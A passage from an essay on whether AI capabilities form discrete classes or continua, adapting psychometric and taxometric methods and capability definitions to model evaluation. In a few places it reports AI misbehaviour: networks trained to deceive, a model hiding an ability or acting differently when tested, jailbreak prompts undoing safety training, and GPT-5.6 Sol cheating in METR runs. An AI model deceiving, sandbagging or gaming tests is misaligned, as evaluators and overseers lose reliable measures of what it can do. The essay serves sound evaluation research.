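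A recent study of AI-written text illustrates these rules. Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, analysed descriptions of a million fictional Koreans from a data set that NVIDIA released. They recorded which of five activities each description mentioned: watching online video, sharing content on social media, gaming, reading digital publications and listening to digital audio.

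Five yes-or-no indicators allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of answers. The proportions of these patterns add up to 100%, so only 31 of them are independent. A model with K classes has K − 1 independent class sizes and 5K probabilities of a mention, or 6K − 1 parameters in total. Five classes need 29 parameters and six need 35. Even unlimited data could not determine 35 parameters from 31 proportions, because many different sets of six classes would fit equally well. Song and Hong therefore could not have found six classes, however many groups there were. The same limit applies to an evaluator who scores networks on five pass-or-fail tests.

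Song and Hong settled on four classes. One centred on video (20.8% of personas), one on reading (3.8%) and one on listening (2.1%), while personas in the largest class (73.3%) mentioned little of anything. The selection rules gave different answers. A fifth class lowered −2 log L by about 31 and added six parameters. The AIC penalty for these is 12, so AIC favoured five classes. The BIC penalty is about 83 with a million records, so BIC favoured four. The likelihood-ratio test favoured every additional class they tried, as they had expected with so much data. They gave BIC priority and noted that the fifth class added no new combination of activities.

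The number of classes BIC favours depends heavily on the number of personas, even if the AI system's way of writing them stays the same. The published figures imply that if the 32 patterns had occurred in the same proportions among only 10,000 personas, BIC would have favoured three classes. With 1,000 personas, it would have favoured one class, meaning no division.

The results also depended on the coding rules. When Song and Hong counted only unambiguous brand names, mentions of listening almost vanished, and so did the listening class. When they also counted more general expressions, the criteria kept improving up to five classes, the most they tried. All their candidate models sorted personas into classes, and none had a continuous dimension. They acknowledge that the classes "do not guarantee that discrete groups exist".

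The results of a search for latent classes can depend on how researchers treat the data and which software they use. Padgett and Tipton simulated answers to ten questions, each with five ordered options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for a population with three real classes. When they treated the options as categories, a version of BIC adjusted for sample size picked three classes every time the estimation worked, but when they treated the same answers as points on a continuous scale, the information criteria hardly ever did. Vermunt, a statistician at Tilburg University, found that two widely used programs calculate the same likelihood-ratio test slightly differently and sometimes get rather different results.

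A simple precaution is to compare latent class models with continuous ones. *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers* reports three profiles of staff, with a BIC of 5733.1. A one-factor model did better, at 5723.5, and a two-factor model better still, at 5676.1. But the two factors largely separated privacy questions with reversed wording from security questions with positive wording, so they may partly reflect how people respond to the wording.

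### Models with both, and models with neither

Classes and dimensions can also occur together. De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005), in *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, separate the question of whether a category's members are alike from the question of whether categories differ in quality or only in amount. A structure is category-like if members are alike and categories differ in quality, and dimension-like if members vary and categories differ only in amount. Languages fit neither description, because speakers of Portuguese vary in fluency, but speaking Portuguese differs in quality from speaking Finnish.

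Factor mixture models suit such cases because they divide the population into classes and allow one or more continuous factors within each class. The networks that learnt to form questions might need such a model, with a class for each rule and a factor for how reliably a network applied it. Grade-of-membership models instead let a case belong partly to several classes. Masyn, Henderson and Greenbaum (2010), in *Exploring the latent structures of psychological constructs in social development*, write that hybrid models have essentially eliminated the boundary between categorical and continuous latent variables. This is true of the available models, since researchers no longer have to choose one type in advance, but populations may still have gaps between classes.

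Other researchers explain correlations without a latent variable. In what psychometricians call network analysis, the network consists of symptoms, which correlate because they cause one another. Insomnia causes tiredness, tiredness makes it hard to concentrate, and trouble at work causes more insomnia. These symptoms can occur together without an underlying depression that produces them all. An AI system's test scores could be linked in the same way. A system that can program might do better at arithmetic because it writes a short program to do the sum, rather than because one general ability produces both scores.

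In *Kinds versus continua*, Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2016) reviewed all these approaches for psychiatry and concluded that kinds and continua are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities. In models that treat a disorder as a network of symptoms changing over time, a disorder such as depression may be categorical for some people and continuous for others. If a person's symptoms reinforce one another strongly, a small disturbance can move the person from healthy to severely ill, with no stable state in between. If the symptoms reinforce one another only weakly, the same person could settle at any level of illness.

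This possibility is a bigger problem for a yes-or-no detector than an ordinary continuum is. On a continuum, an evaluator can at least choose a cut-off and apply it to every network. If a property were two-valued in some networks and graded in others, the same cut-off would mark a real gap in the first group but be arbitrary in the second.

### What is relative and what could settle it

Correlations indicate how many dimensions the shared variation needs, which is one in the worked example, but not whether the cases are spread along that dimension or bunched at two points on it. If correlations are the only evidence, the claim that there are two classes therefore depends on the measurement model. The number of classes also depends on factors such as the assumed shape of the scores, the coding of the answers, the criterion used to choose that number and the sample size.

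Whether any networks lie between the skilled and the unskilled is still a fact about the networks, even if two evaluators with the same correlations are both unable to establish it. Some of the missing evidence is in the raw scores, where taxometric tests look for traces of a gap, and the rest has to come from outside the scores.

One kind of outside evidence can help show whether the indicators have a common cause. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (2020) shows that a variable that can affect the indicators only through the factor must shift them in proportion to their loadings. Suppose one test has a loading of 1 and another a loading of 0.5, and developers add training data meant to raise the underlying skill. If the average on the first test rises by 0.4, the average on the second should rise by 0.2. If the second doesn't move, either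 the new data did something besides raising a shared skill, or there was no shared skill to raise. The same reasoning works for two classes, with the distances between the class means in place of the loadings. Proportional shifts would therefore support kindhood, in the sense of a shared cause, but wouldn't show whether the property is discrete.

Watching how cases change is a more useful test of discreteness. According to *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, change should be smooth if the latent variable is a dimension and should come in jumps if it is a taxon. Borsboom and colleagues likewise recommend experiments and repeated measurements of the same individuals. These are easier to carry out on neural networks than on patients, because researchers can save many checkpoints of a training run and repeat the run from other random seeds. They have to follow each run separately,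 because if every network acquires a skill in a single jump but at a different point in training, the average over all runs will still rise smoothly.

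## Taxometric tests and how to run them on AI systems

The psychologist Paul Meehl conjectured that vulnerability to schizophrenia is a taxon, a group that exists regardless of where psychiatrists draw the diagnostic line. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers first used taxometric tests to check this conjecture. Correlations between symptoms couldn't settle it, and a latent class model would have assumed that distinct groups exist. Taxometric tests instead check for other patterns that a taxon would produce in the scores. If there are two groups, nearly all the cases with very low scores belong to one and nearly all those with very high scores belong to the other, while the cases in the middle are a mixture. Some statistics differ between a mixture and a uniform group, so they should change along the range of scores in a way that they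 wouldn't on a continuum.

Several procedures use different mathematics to look for such changes. Stamovlasis and colleagues explain that researchers base their conclusion on agreement among the results, not on a single statistical test. The earlier example of nine tests of skill at writing attack code shows how each procedure works. In one version, half of the networks are skilled and average +1 on every test, while the other half average −1. In the other, skill follows a bell curve and there are no groups.

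### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut". The researcher sorts the cases by their scores on one indicator, the input, and splits them at some point. The researcher then calculates the average score on a second indicator, the output, for the cases above the cut and subtracts the average for those below it. The researcher repeats this for many cuts and plots the differences as a curve.

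Suppose there are 100 networks. The 50 skilled ones average +1 on the output test, the other 50 average −1, and the input test sorts the two groups perfectly. A cut after the top ten has only skilled networks above it, averaging +1. The 40 skilled and 50 unskilled networks below it average −0.11, so the difference between the two averages is 1.11. A cut after the top 50 separates the groups exactly, and the difference is 2. The curve therefore peaks where the groups meet. When skill follows a bell curve, the difference is smallest in the middle, so the curve is shaped like a bowl. The difference is about 1.60 for a cut at the halfway point and 1.95 for a cut that separates the top tenth, because the networks at the extreme are so far from everyone else. Real tests sort less accurately, which makes both shapes less pronounced.

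MAXCOV, or "maximum covariance", uses one input and two outputs. The researcher sorts the cases by the input, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance of the two outputs within each slice. Suppose that a share p of the networks in a slice are skilled, and that skilled networks average d_x higher than unskilled ones on test x and d_y higher on test y. The slice's average on x is then p·d_x above the average of the unskilled networks. Skilled networks are on average (1 − p)d_x above the slice's average, and unskilled ones are p·d_x below it. The same holds for y. If the two tests are unrelated within each group, the individual deviations cancel out and only the group differences contribute to the covariance:

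$$\text{cov}(x,y) = p(1-p)^2 d_x d_y + (1-p)p^2 d_x d_y = p(1-p)\,d_x d_y$$

The group differences stay the same from slice to slice, but p changes, so the curve peaks at the slice with the most even mixture. With both differences equal to 2, as in the example, the covariance is 1.0 in a slice with equal numbers of skilled and unskilled networks. It falls to 0.36 where one network in ten is skilled, about 1.1 points below the average on the input test, and to zero where all the networks belong to one group.

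If skill is continuous, networks in the same narrow slice have similar but not identical skill, and the remaining differences make the two outputs covary. In the bell-curve version of the example, the remaining variance in skill is 0.5 in every slice, so the covariance is also 0.5 and the curve is flat. The two versions have identical correlations over the whole population, but MAXCOV can distinguish them because it measures how the covariance changes from slice to slice.

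MAXCOV takes the indicators three at a time, which produces 252 curves for nine tests. MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue") produces only nine because it compares each input indicator with all the remaining indicators at once. The researcher moves a window along the input in small, overlapping steps and, in each window, calculates the largest eigenvalue of the remaining indicators' covariance matrix, which measures how strongly they vary together. As with MAXCOV, a peak suggests a taxon and a flat curve suggests a dimension.

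In L-Mode, or "latent mode", the researcher fits a single-factor model to all the indicators without using slices, estimates each case's score on that factor, and plots the distribution of the scores. Two peaks suggest a taxon and one peak suggests a dimension, much as the averages of the nine tests had two peaks in one version of the example and one in the other.

### Comparing real curves with simulated ones

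Real curves are rarely this clear. If most people have no symptoms, for example, the scores bunch at the bottom, and a continuum can produce a curve that rises towards one end and looks like part of a peak. For many years researchers judged the curves mainly by eye. In 2007 Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron introduced a numerical alternative, the comparison curve fit index (CCFI), which compares the real curve with curves from simulated data.

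Kliem, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, used the index to ask whether gaming addiction is a taxon. They had questionnaires from 36,630 German ninth-graders. For each procedure they simulated two populations of 100,000 people, one with two groups and one with a continuum, and gave both the same skew and the same correlations as the real answers. They drew 100 samples from each population and ran the procedure on every sample. They then measured the typical distance (the root mean square) between the real curve and each type of simulated curve, and calculated:

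$$\text{CCFI} = \frac{\text{Fit}_{\text{Dim}}}{\text{Fit}_{\text{Dim}} + \text{Fit}_{\text{Cat}}}$$

FitDim is the real curve's distance from the dimensional curve, and FitCat is its distance from the categorical curve, so a larger value of either means a worse fit. If FitDim is 0.06 and FitCat is 0.02, the index is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, which favours a taxon. An index of 0.5 means that the two fit equally well.

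To simulate a population with two groups, the researcher has to assume a size for the taxon. Kliem and colleagues repeated the analysis for sizes from 2.5% to 97.5% of the population, in steps of 2.5 percentage points. If a taxon existed, the index should have been highest near its true size, but it stayed well below 0.5 at every assumed size. It averaged 0.311 for the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic manual and 0.175 for the four criteria of the World Health Organization. The values were lower for boys than for girls, but favoured a dimension for both sexes under both definitions.

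Researchers disagree about which values are too close to 0.5 to interpret. Haslam and colleagues treat 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous, while Stamovlasis and colleagues prefer 0.4 to 0.6. Stamovlasis and colleagues first tried the procedures on artificial data with a known structure and got 0.900 for a taxon and 0.266 for a continuum. With real data on how schoolchildren understand scientific ideas, they got 0.544, 0.405 and 0.373 in three studies. The 0.405 result is ambiguous under their range but dimensional under the narrower range that Haslam and colleagues use.

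### The record in psychology

Most psychological differences tested this way turned out to be dimensions. Haslam and colleagues collected 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index, on subjects ranging from depression to religious fundamentalism and handedness. Of these, 75.7% favoured a dimension, 16.7% favoured a taxon and 7.6% were ambiguous. The findings did not favour taxa overall in any of the 17 fields they covered, and mental disorders were no more likely to be taxa than ordinary differences in personality. The best candidates for taxa, with support from repeated independent studies, were alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia.

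In studies that did not use the index, 57.8% of findings favoured a taxon. After adjusting for subject matter, Haslam and colleagues found that studies using the index were 4.88 times more likely to report a dimension, and concluded that many of the earlier taxa were spurious. Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2011) had earlier reviewed 311 findings. The original researchers had reported taxa in 38.9% of these, but the reviewers estimated that the true figure was 14.0%.

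This record is a reason to doubt claims of taxa in people, but it may be a poor guide to neural networks. Most human traits, such as high blood pressure, have many small causes, which tend to produce a dimension rather than a taxon. Meehl argued that a taxon can arise from one specific cause or a fork in development. A backdoor can have one specific cause, because somebody planted it.

### The dispute over autism

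Autism looks at first like the disorder with the strongest case for a taxon, and the dispute about it bears directly on AI research. In *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder*, Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues (2023) formed ten sets of indicators from seven samples, using measurements that included eye-tracking, observation by clinicians and questionnaires for parents. The index was above 0.5 for all ten sets, ranging from 0.518 to 0.745, and they concluded that autism is a category that corresponds closely to the clinical diagnosis.

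The evidence for the category was much more stable than the estimates of its size. Frazier and colleagues grouped the items of one parent questionnaire in three different ways, and the estimated share of children who belonged to the taxon was 54%, 84% and 37%. If there is a real boundary, at least two of these estimates put it in the wrong place.

In *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, James, Dubey and colleagues (2016) also found a taxon in 1,139 adults' answers to a questionnaire about autistic traits. Here too the estimates of its size differed, from about 36% of the sample with MAMBAC to around 15% with the other procedures. Some participants came from online forums for autistic people and their families. James and colleagues didn't consider this a problem, because they were studying the questionnaire rather than the diagnosis and wanted a wide range of scores.

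Merging people recruited in different ways, such as patients from a clinic and volunteers from the general public, may be a serious problem for taxometric tests. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and language disorders. Researchers found a taxon in 20 of the 31 analyses with evident or suspected merging, but in only 8 of the 54 where merging was probably absent. All four studies that tested whether autism itself is a taxon had merged samples to some degree.

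Toffalini and colleagues then simulated the effect of merging. They assumed a trait that follows a bell curve, with no taxon, and a diagnosis for everyone in the top 1%. They drew 1,000 people from the general population, added 1,000 with the diagnosis, and ran the taxometric procedures. Over 1,000 repetitions, the index had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median was 0.47. Merging made a continuum look almost exactly like a taxon because the combined sample contained far more people from the extreme than from the range just below it.

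Frazier and colleagues argued that their result was unlikely to come from merging, since their samples also included children with other developmental disorders. But in one of their data sets four out of five children had autism, so the high end was still heavily over-represented compared with the general population. Toffalini and colleagues found one piece of relatively unbiased evidence for a taxon, an earlier analysis of the unaffected siblings of autistic children. They concluded that autism has more support as a category than ADHD, but that the samples don't allow a definite answer. The high index values don't change this, because a continuum with a merged sample would produce them too.

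### What the data must be like

Taxometric tests also need suitable data, usually at least 300 cases. At least 5% of the cases, and preferably 10%, should belong to the supposed taxon. The absolute number of members matters most, so a very large sample can make up for a low percentage. MAMBAC needs only two indicators, but the other procedures need at least three, and scores should have at least four possible values. An evaluator whose tests only produce a pass or a fail would have to combine several of them into one score.

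Each indicator must also separate the supposed members from the non-members, and the standard requirement is a difference of at least 1.25 standard deviations. Within each group, the indicators should be nearly unrelated, with correlations no higher than 0.30, because the derivation of the MAXCOV peak assumes this. To check these conditions, researchers need a provisional division into groups, which they usually get from a diagnosis or a cut-off score.

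Passing these checks isn't evidence of a taxon. In the bell-curve version of the nine tests, an evaluator could split the networks at the average total score. The two halves would differ by about 1.5 standard deviations on each test, and the correlation within each half would be about 0.23, so the data would meet both conditions even though no groups exist.

Failing the checks is harder to interpret. Among the German ninth-graders without a provisional diagnosis, the symptoms had an average correlation of 0.42 or 0.51, depending on the definition of the disorder. This could be grounds for disqualifying the data, but Kliem and colleagues argue that difficulty in finding indicators with low correlations within groups may itself suggest a continuum, since members of a supposed group would still differ in severity. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that only researchers who find a taxon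 have to meet the requirement of low within-group correlations. Those who find a dimension can treat failure to meet it as further support.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long objected that taxometric analysis has no formal null hypothesis, a default assumption that the researcher either rejects or keeps, so an analyst who hopes for a taxon can choose procedures and read the curves in ways that favor one. Proponents reply that the CCFI compares the two structures directly and leaves less to the analyst's judgement. They also cite simulations in which the index, averaged over several procedures, identified the right structure in at least 98% of cases. These simulations are good evidence that the calculation works, but they can't show that a researcher recruited the right people, and the calculation can't correct a sampling mistake such as the merged samples in the autism studies.

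The procedures also test for only two possibilities. They can't detect three or more groups, so Frazier and colleagues supplemented them with latent class models of up to five classes. They also can't easily represent a property that is two-valued in some cases and graded in others. Stamovlasis and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for their ambiguous results. Some children may replace one explanation of a physical phenomenon with another all at once, while others revise their ideas piece by piece.

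Pooling different properties can also produce an ambiguous result. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* reports an index of 0.18 for secondary pupils' confidence in their own ability, which clearly indicates a dimension, and indices between 0.24 and 0.28 for three kinds of motivation. Analysing the three kinds together gave conflicting results, with an index of 0.54 from MAXEIG and 0.30 or less from the other procedures. An evaluator who pooled tests of hacking, persuasion and biology as "dangerous capability" could get an equally unclear result, even if each of the three were a simple continuum.

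### Designing a study of AI systems

A short search in October 2026 found no published taxometric analysis of AI systems. The closest result was *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which divides the abilities of language networks into 14 domains and 91 subskills. It takes these categories from textbooks and earlier research and does not test whether networks fall into groups. A first taxometric study would therefore have to adapt methods that psychologists developed for people.

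The evaluator must first choose the unit of analysis, which affects how easily the study can reach the minimum of 300 cases. This is easy with single responses from one network, provided that each answers a different question, but harder with training runs. The Pythia study had 50 runs and the largest group in the question formation study had 80, which is too few for a standard taxometric test even though the question formation results had two peaks. Reaching 300 runs is feasible only with small networks.

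The indicators should measure the same property in different formats. If all nine tests of attack-code skill are multiple-choice and require a single-letter answer, some networks will write a paragraph instead, and an automatic marker will give them zero on every test. The analysis could then find a taxon of networks that follow the answer format. For attack code, the evaluator could combine the share of known flaws that a network finds in a program, the number of attempts it needs to produce a working exploit in an isolated test environment, and an expert's rating of its written explanation. Frazier and colleagues added eye-tracking to questionnaires and clinicians' ratings for a similar reason. A clinician may compare each child with a mental picture of a typical patient, which could make the scores look more categorical than the children are. Someone who rates answers as "deceptive" could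 introduce the same bias.

The difficulty of the questions also affects how scores are distributed. If all the questions in a test are about equally hard, networks slightly below that level will fail most of them and networks slightly above it will pass most of them, so scores will cluster at both ends even if skill varies smoothly. A test with questions from very easy to very hard will spread the scores more evenly.

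Next, the evaluator simulates the two standard comparison populations, one with two groups and one with a continuum. These simulations assume that cases are independent and that the sample represents the population. To make the result more trustworthy, the evaluator can also simulate a continuum with the same flaws as the real sample, such as several versions of the same network or too few networks in the middle range, and run the entire analysis on it many times. If the index often comes out above 0.55, a similar value for the real networks isn't evidence of a taxon. Toffalini and colleagues used this kind of simulation to show the problem with merged samples.

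Finally, the evaluator should fix the indicators, the number of slices and the ambiguous range in advance, then repeat the analysis on new networks and new test questions. The second sample must also be large enough for the analysis. *Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, could run its taxometric analysis only on the main sample because the replication sample was too small. A taxon that reappears should also predict something the indicators didn't measure. For example, if networks in the "skilled" group are no better at attacking an unfamiliar system than their scores predict, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction.

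### Related networks and rare abilities

Patients in a sample are usually independent cases, but networks often are not. A developer may release several sizes and versions of one network, and other people may retrain each of them. Their scores will be similar because they share training data and often weights. Suppose a sample of 300 networks consists of 150 modified copies of one strong network and 150 of one weak network. MAXCOV would probably show a clear peak, but the sample contains only two independent cases, and any two networks of different strength would have produced the same result.

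Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this problem by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each family and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. With ten families of 30 networks and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 24.2, so 300 networks provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The correction applies to averages, and its effect on taxometric curves may differ, but it shows how much the raw count can overstate the evidence. The evaluator could use one network from each family, or leave out one family at a time and check whether the peak remains. Haslam and colleagues had a similar problem with their 317 findings, since findings from the same article tend to agree. In their statistical model, which accounts for this, differences between articles made up three quarters of the systematic variation in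 the index.

Evaluators most want to classify frontier networks, the most capable systems at any given time, but there are very few of them. If only ten out of 300 networks had a dangerous ability, they would make up 3.3% of the sample, below the 5% minimum. Adding hundreds of weaker networks wouldn't help, because only ten would still have the ability. With so few members, the tests may miss a real taxon. Toffalini and colleagues give this warning about studies of language impairment in which fewer than 60 of about 600 children had the condition.

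Adding modified copies of the frontier networks to enlarge the group would over-represent the top of the range, as the diagnosed patients did in the merged samples, and the copies would be related to the original ten. Leaving out networks of middling ability to raise the share of strong ones would itself create a gap. If only a handful of networks have an ability, a taxometric test across networks may be impossible. Researchers would then have to study training runs, checkpoints or responses instead, and would be answering a different question.

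### Taxa that the experimenter made

Safety researchers often work with model organisms, networks that they deliberately train to have a problem so that they can test methods for finding it. If they train 150 networks to deceive users and 150 to be honest, then measure all 300 on several indicators, a taxometric test will very likely find two groups because the researchers made two groups. Psychologists encounter a similar problem when they merge samples, and they call the resulting groups "institutional pseudotaxa". For the same reason, Haslam and colleagues excluded studies of experimentally manipulated variables.

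The comparison with merged samples isn't exact. Toffalini and colleagues simulated a continuum with too many cases from one end and no taxon. The 150 deceptive networks may form a real taxon, with their training as the common cause. But even if they do, that is no evidence about whether networks that nobody trained to deceive also fall into two groups.

Model organisms are still useful in a taxometric study as a check on the indicators. If the procedures can't find the two groups that the researchers deliberately made, they are unlikely to find a subtler division among other networks. A dimensional result for ordinary networks is more convincing if the same indicators detected the planted groups. But detecting those groups doesn't show that the indicators would find a subtler division, because they may separate only extreme cases.

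Researchers could also avoid building in a gap by varying the training gradually. They could give each of 300 networks a different proportion of deceptive examples, from none to all in equal steps, instead of using only two mixtures. If the networks' behaviour then varied smoothly, the two groups in the original experiment would have come from the choice of two mixtures. If most networks ended up either almost always honest or almost always deceptive, the training process would have produced the gap. The choice of steps could still affect the result, because equal steps would leave hardly any networks with less than 1% deceptive examples, and behaviour might change most in that range. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with finer steps at the low end.

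## What a capability is and how many there are

An evaluator who runs a taxometric study of attack-code skill assumes that all nine tests measure one capability. To defend that assumption, they would have to explain what it takes for a network to have a capability and how to tell whether tests measure one capability or several.

### Success if it tried

The simplest account is that a network can do whatever it has done. Harding and Sharadin reject this by imagining a program that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. It could answer any chemistry question correctly by luck, but nobody would say it can do chemistry. They think most practitioners have a better account in mind, in which a network can do a task if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions.

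That account can still credit a system with a capability it lacks. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised these vases' labels, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, which happens to give the same result. Networks take similar shortcuts. BERT, an early language network, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Its scores fell when researchers wrote test sentences for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

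Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases with a condition borrowed from an old philosophical analysis of human abilities. Roughly, a network has a capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which the network reliably succeeds at X, across suitable questions, when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X.

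A network can "try" to do a task in this sense without having intentions, as long as that explanation best predicts how it would have responded to a different input. Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two parts. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a network answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and writing "plus" instead of the symbol should not. A network that the user has told to answer 57 to everything fails the first part. One that the user has told to pick a random number between 50 and 60, and that happens to pick 57, fails the second.

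The test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so the second part of the test can't be applied. The test also can't reliably detect a network that hides an ability, such as one that deliberately makes every sum one too high. That network's answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so by this test it is trying to add, and it appears unable to add because its answers are always wrong. The definition itself works better here, because "adding and then adding one more" explains the answers better than "adding" does. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests sometimes won't settle which explanation is best, and that evaluators may then have to look at the computation inside the network.

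### How reliable, and under which conditions

Harding and Sharadin don't say how often a network must succeed to have a capability. They note that the threshold depends on the capability, and that even a single situation in which a network produces hate speech may be a concern. A 1% success rate may be enough for writing working exploits, because an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. For bookkeeping, 99% accuracy per entry may be too low, since the network would have only about a 37% chance of completing 100 entries without an error.

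An average score also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of unreliability. A network with a score of 80% may answer the same four fifths of the questions correctly every time, or it may answer each question correctly four times out of five. Only repeated runs can show which is the case. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), the network Gemini 2.5 Pro searched pictures of boxes for hidden tokens. Its average score over three identical runs was 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so an evaluator would have learned very little from one run.

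Harding and Sharadin take a network to be its weights and architecture. They count everything around it that can affect its answers as a background condition, including the prompt's wording, the procedure for choosing each piece of output, content filters and other surrounding software. They regard this boundary as largely a convention and suggest that anything evaluators keep fixed across all their tests can count as part of the network.

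Because the definition requires success under only some conditions, a network can have a capability that is never exercised. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the network behind it could still produce such outputs, although the product as a whole could not. Similarly, a person keeps the general ability to break vases when one particular vase is wrapped in thick padding. The definition also makes a capability much easier to establish than to rule out, because success under one set of conditions is enough to establish it, while after any number of failures another prompt might still have worked.

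Safety training usually affects whether a network tries to do a task. Developers often train a network towards the answers that people rate highly, which makes harmful answers rarer. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities this training doesn't change how well the network does when it tries. Their evidence is that a little further training, or a prompt designed to get around the safety training, often brings back the suppressed behaviour.

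If training worked so perfectly that the network never tried to produce hate speech under any conditions, most people would say it had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the network would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin can avoid this problem by requiring that the network have some practically available action that, if tried, would typically result in its doing X. They suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. This requirement fits the intuition about perfect training, but it adds another matter of degree, because the probability can be tiny without being zero.

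### Levels and tendencies

Psychometricians treat a capability as a level, and predict success by comparing that level with the difficulty of the task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use a standard formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the network's level, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. When the level equals the difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With θ = 2 and a = 1, the network succeeds 73% of the time at difficulty 1 and 12% of the time at difficulty 4. With a = 5, it succeeds more than 99% of the time at difficulty 1 and almost never at difficulty 4. An evaluator who tried only those two tasks would see what looks like a clear division between what the network can and can't do, although its level is on a continuous scale.

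Unlike a yes-or-no definition, the formula predicts results on tasks that nobody has tried yet, provided somebody can judge their difficulty. Psychometricians traditionally estimated difficulty from many test takers' scores. Researchers can now have a language network rate each task against a written scale, so a network's estimated level need not depend on which other networks are in the sample. But the formula doesn't distinguish inability from unwillingness. A network that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate people may do badly on tests of persuasion, and the formula would then assign it a low level.

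Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore measure propensities, which are systematic tendencies to behave in a certain way. More of a capability should never hurt, but a network can have too much or too little of a propensity. Suppose it must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. An overcautious network will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. Only networks with an intermediate attitude to risk will choose well, which the researchers represent by multiplying two curves:

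$$P(\text{success}) = A \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - l)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(u - \theta)}}$$

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the range. If there is no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for a capability.

They tried this on six families of networks, increasing or decreasing four propensities: risk-taking, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and a readiness to answer without knowing. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and combining propensities with capabilities predicted success better than either alone. The method may be harder to apply to deception, because the researchers chose questions easy enough that skill would not limit the score, and because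 a deceptive network might behave differently when it recognised a test.

Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction when they recommend reporting how often a network tries to do something as well as whether it succeeds when it tries. For example, two networks could be equally good at writing fraudulent emails, but one might write them for anybody who asks while the other almost never does. They would have the same capability but pose different risks. If a thief copied the second network and removed its safety training, the difference in risk could disappear.

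### Two measurements that depend on the conditions

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a network's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the network completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 METR published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some of its runs. The time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

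A second case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. A network takes the test through a harness, software that passes it each situation and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. The second harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the network has in view.

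Despite these cases, capabilities could be real in the way that solubility is. About 360 grams of table salt dissolve in a litre of water at room temperature, but hardly any dissolves in cooking oil. Solubility depends on the solvent and the temperature, yet salt really is soluble in water, and its structure explains why. If capabilities are like this, the two ARC-AGI-3 scores don't conflict, because each measures what GPT-6 Astra does with a particular harness.

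Which score to use depends on the purpose. The ARC Prize Foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing networks, because it tests them all in the same way. Harding and Sharadin hold that a fair comparison gives each network the conditions that suit it best, since a single prompt or harness may hinder some networks more than others. The higher score is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a network could be, provided that the harness isn't solving the tasks itself. If the harness is complex enough, Harding and Sharadin would count it and the network together as a new system, and the higher score would then be that system's score.

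The comparison with solubility works less well for the METR figures, because they come from scoring the same behaviour in different ways, not from testing under different conditions. Harding and Sharadin's definition suggests that a run is not an attempt, and that the evaluator should leave it out, if the best explanation of it is that the network was aiming at a high score and not at doing the task. But leaving out such runs could distort the estimate. If a network cheats mostly on the longest tasks, the estimate will depend heavily on the few honest attempts at long tasks that remain.

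The published time horizon therefore depends on a choice METR had to make. But once the scoring rule and the harness are fixed, there is a fact about how often GPT-5.6 Sol completes tasks of a given length, even if METR's tasks can't establish it precisely.

### One capability or eight

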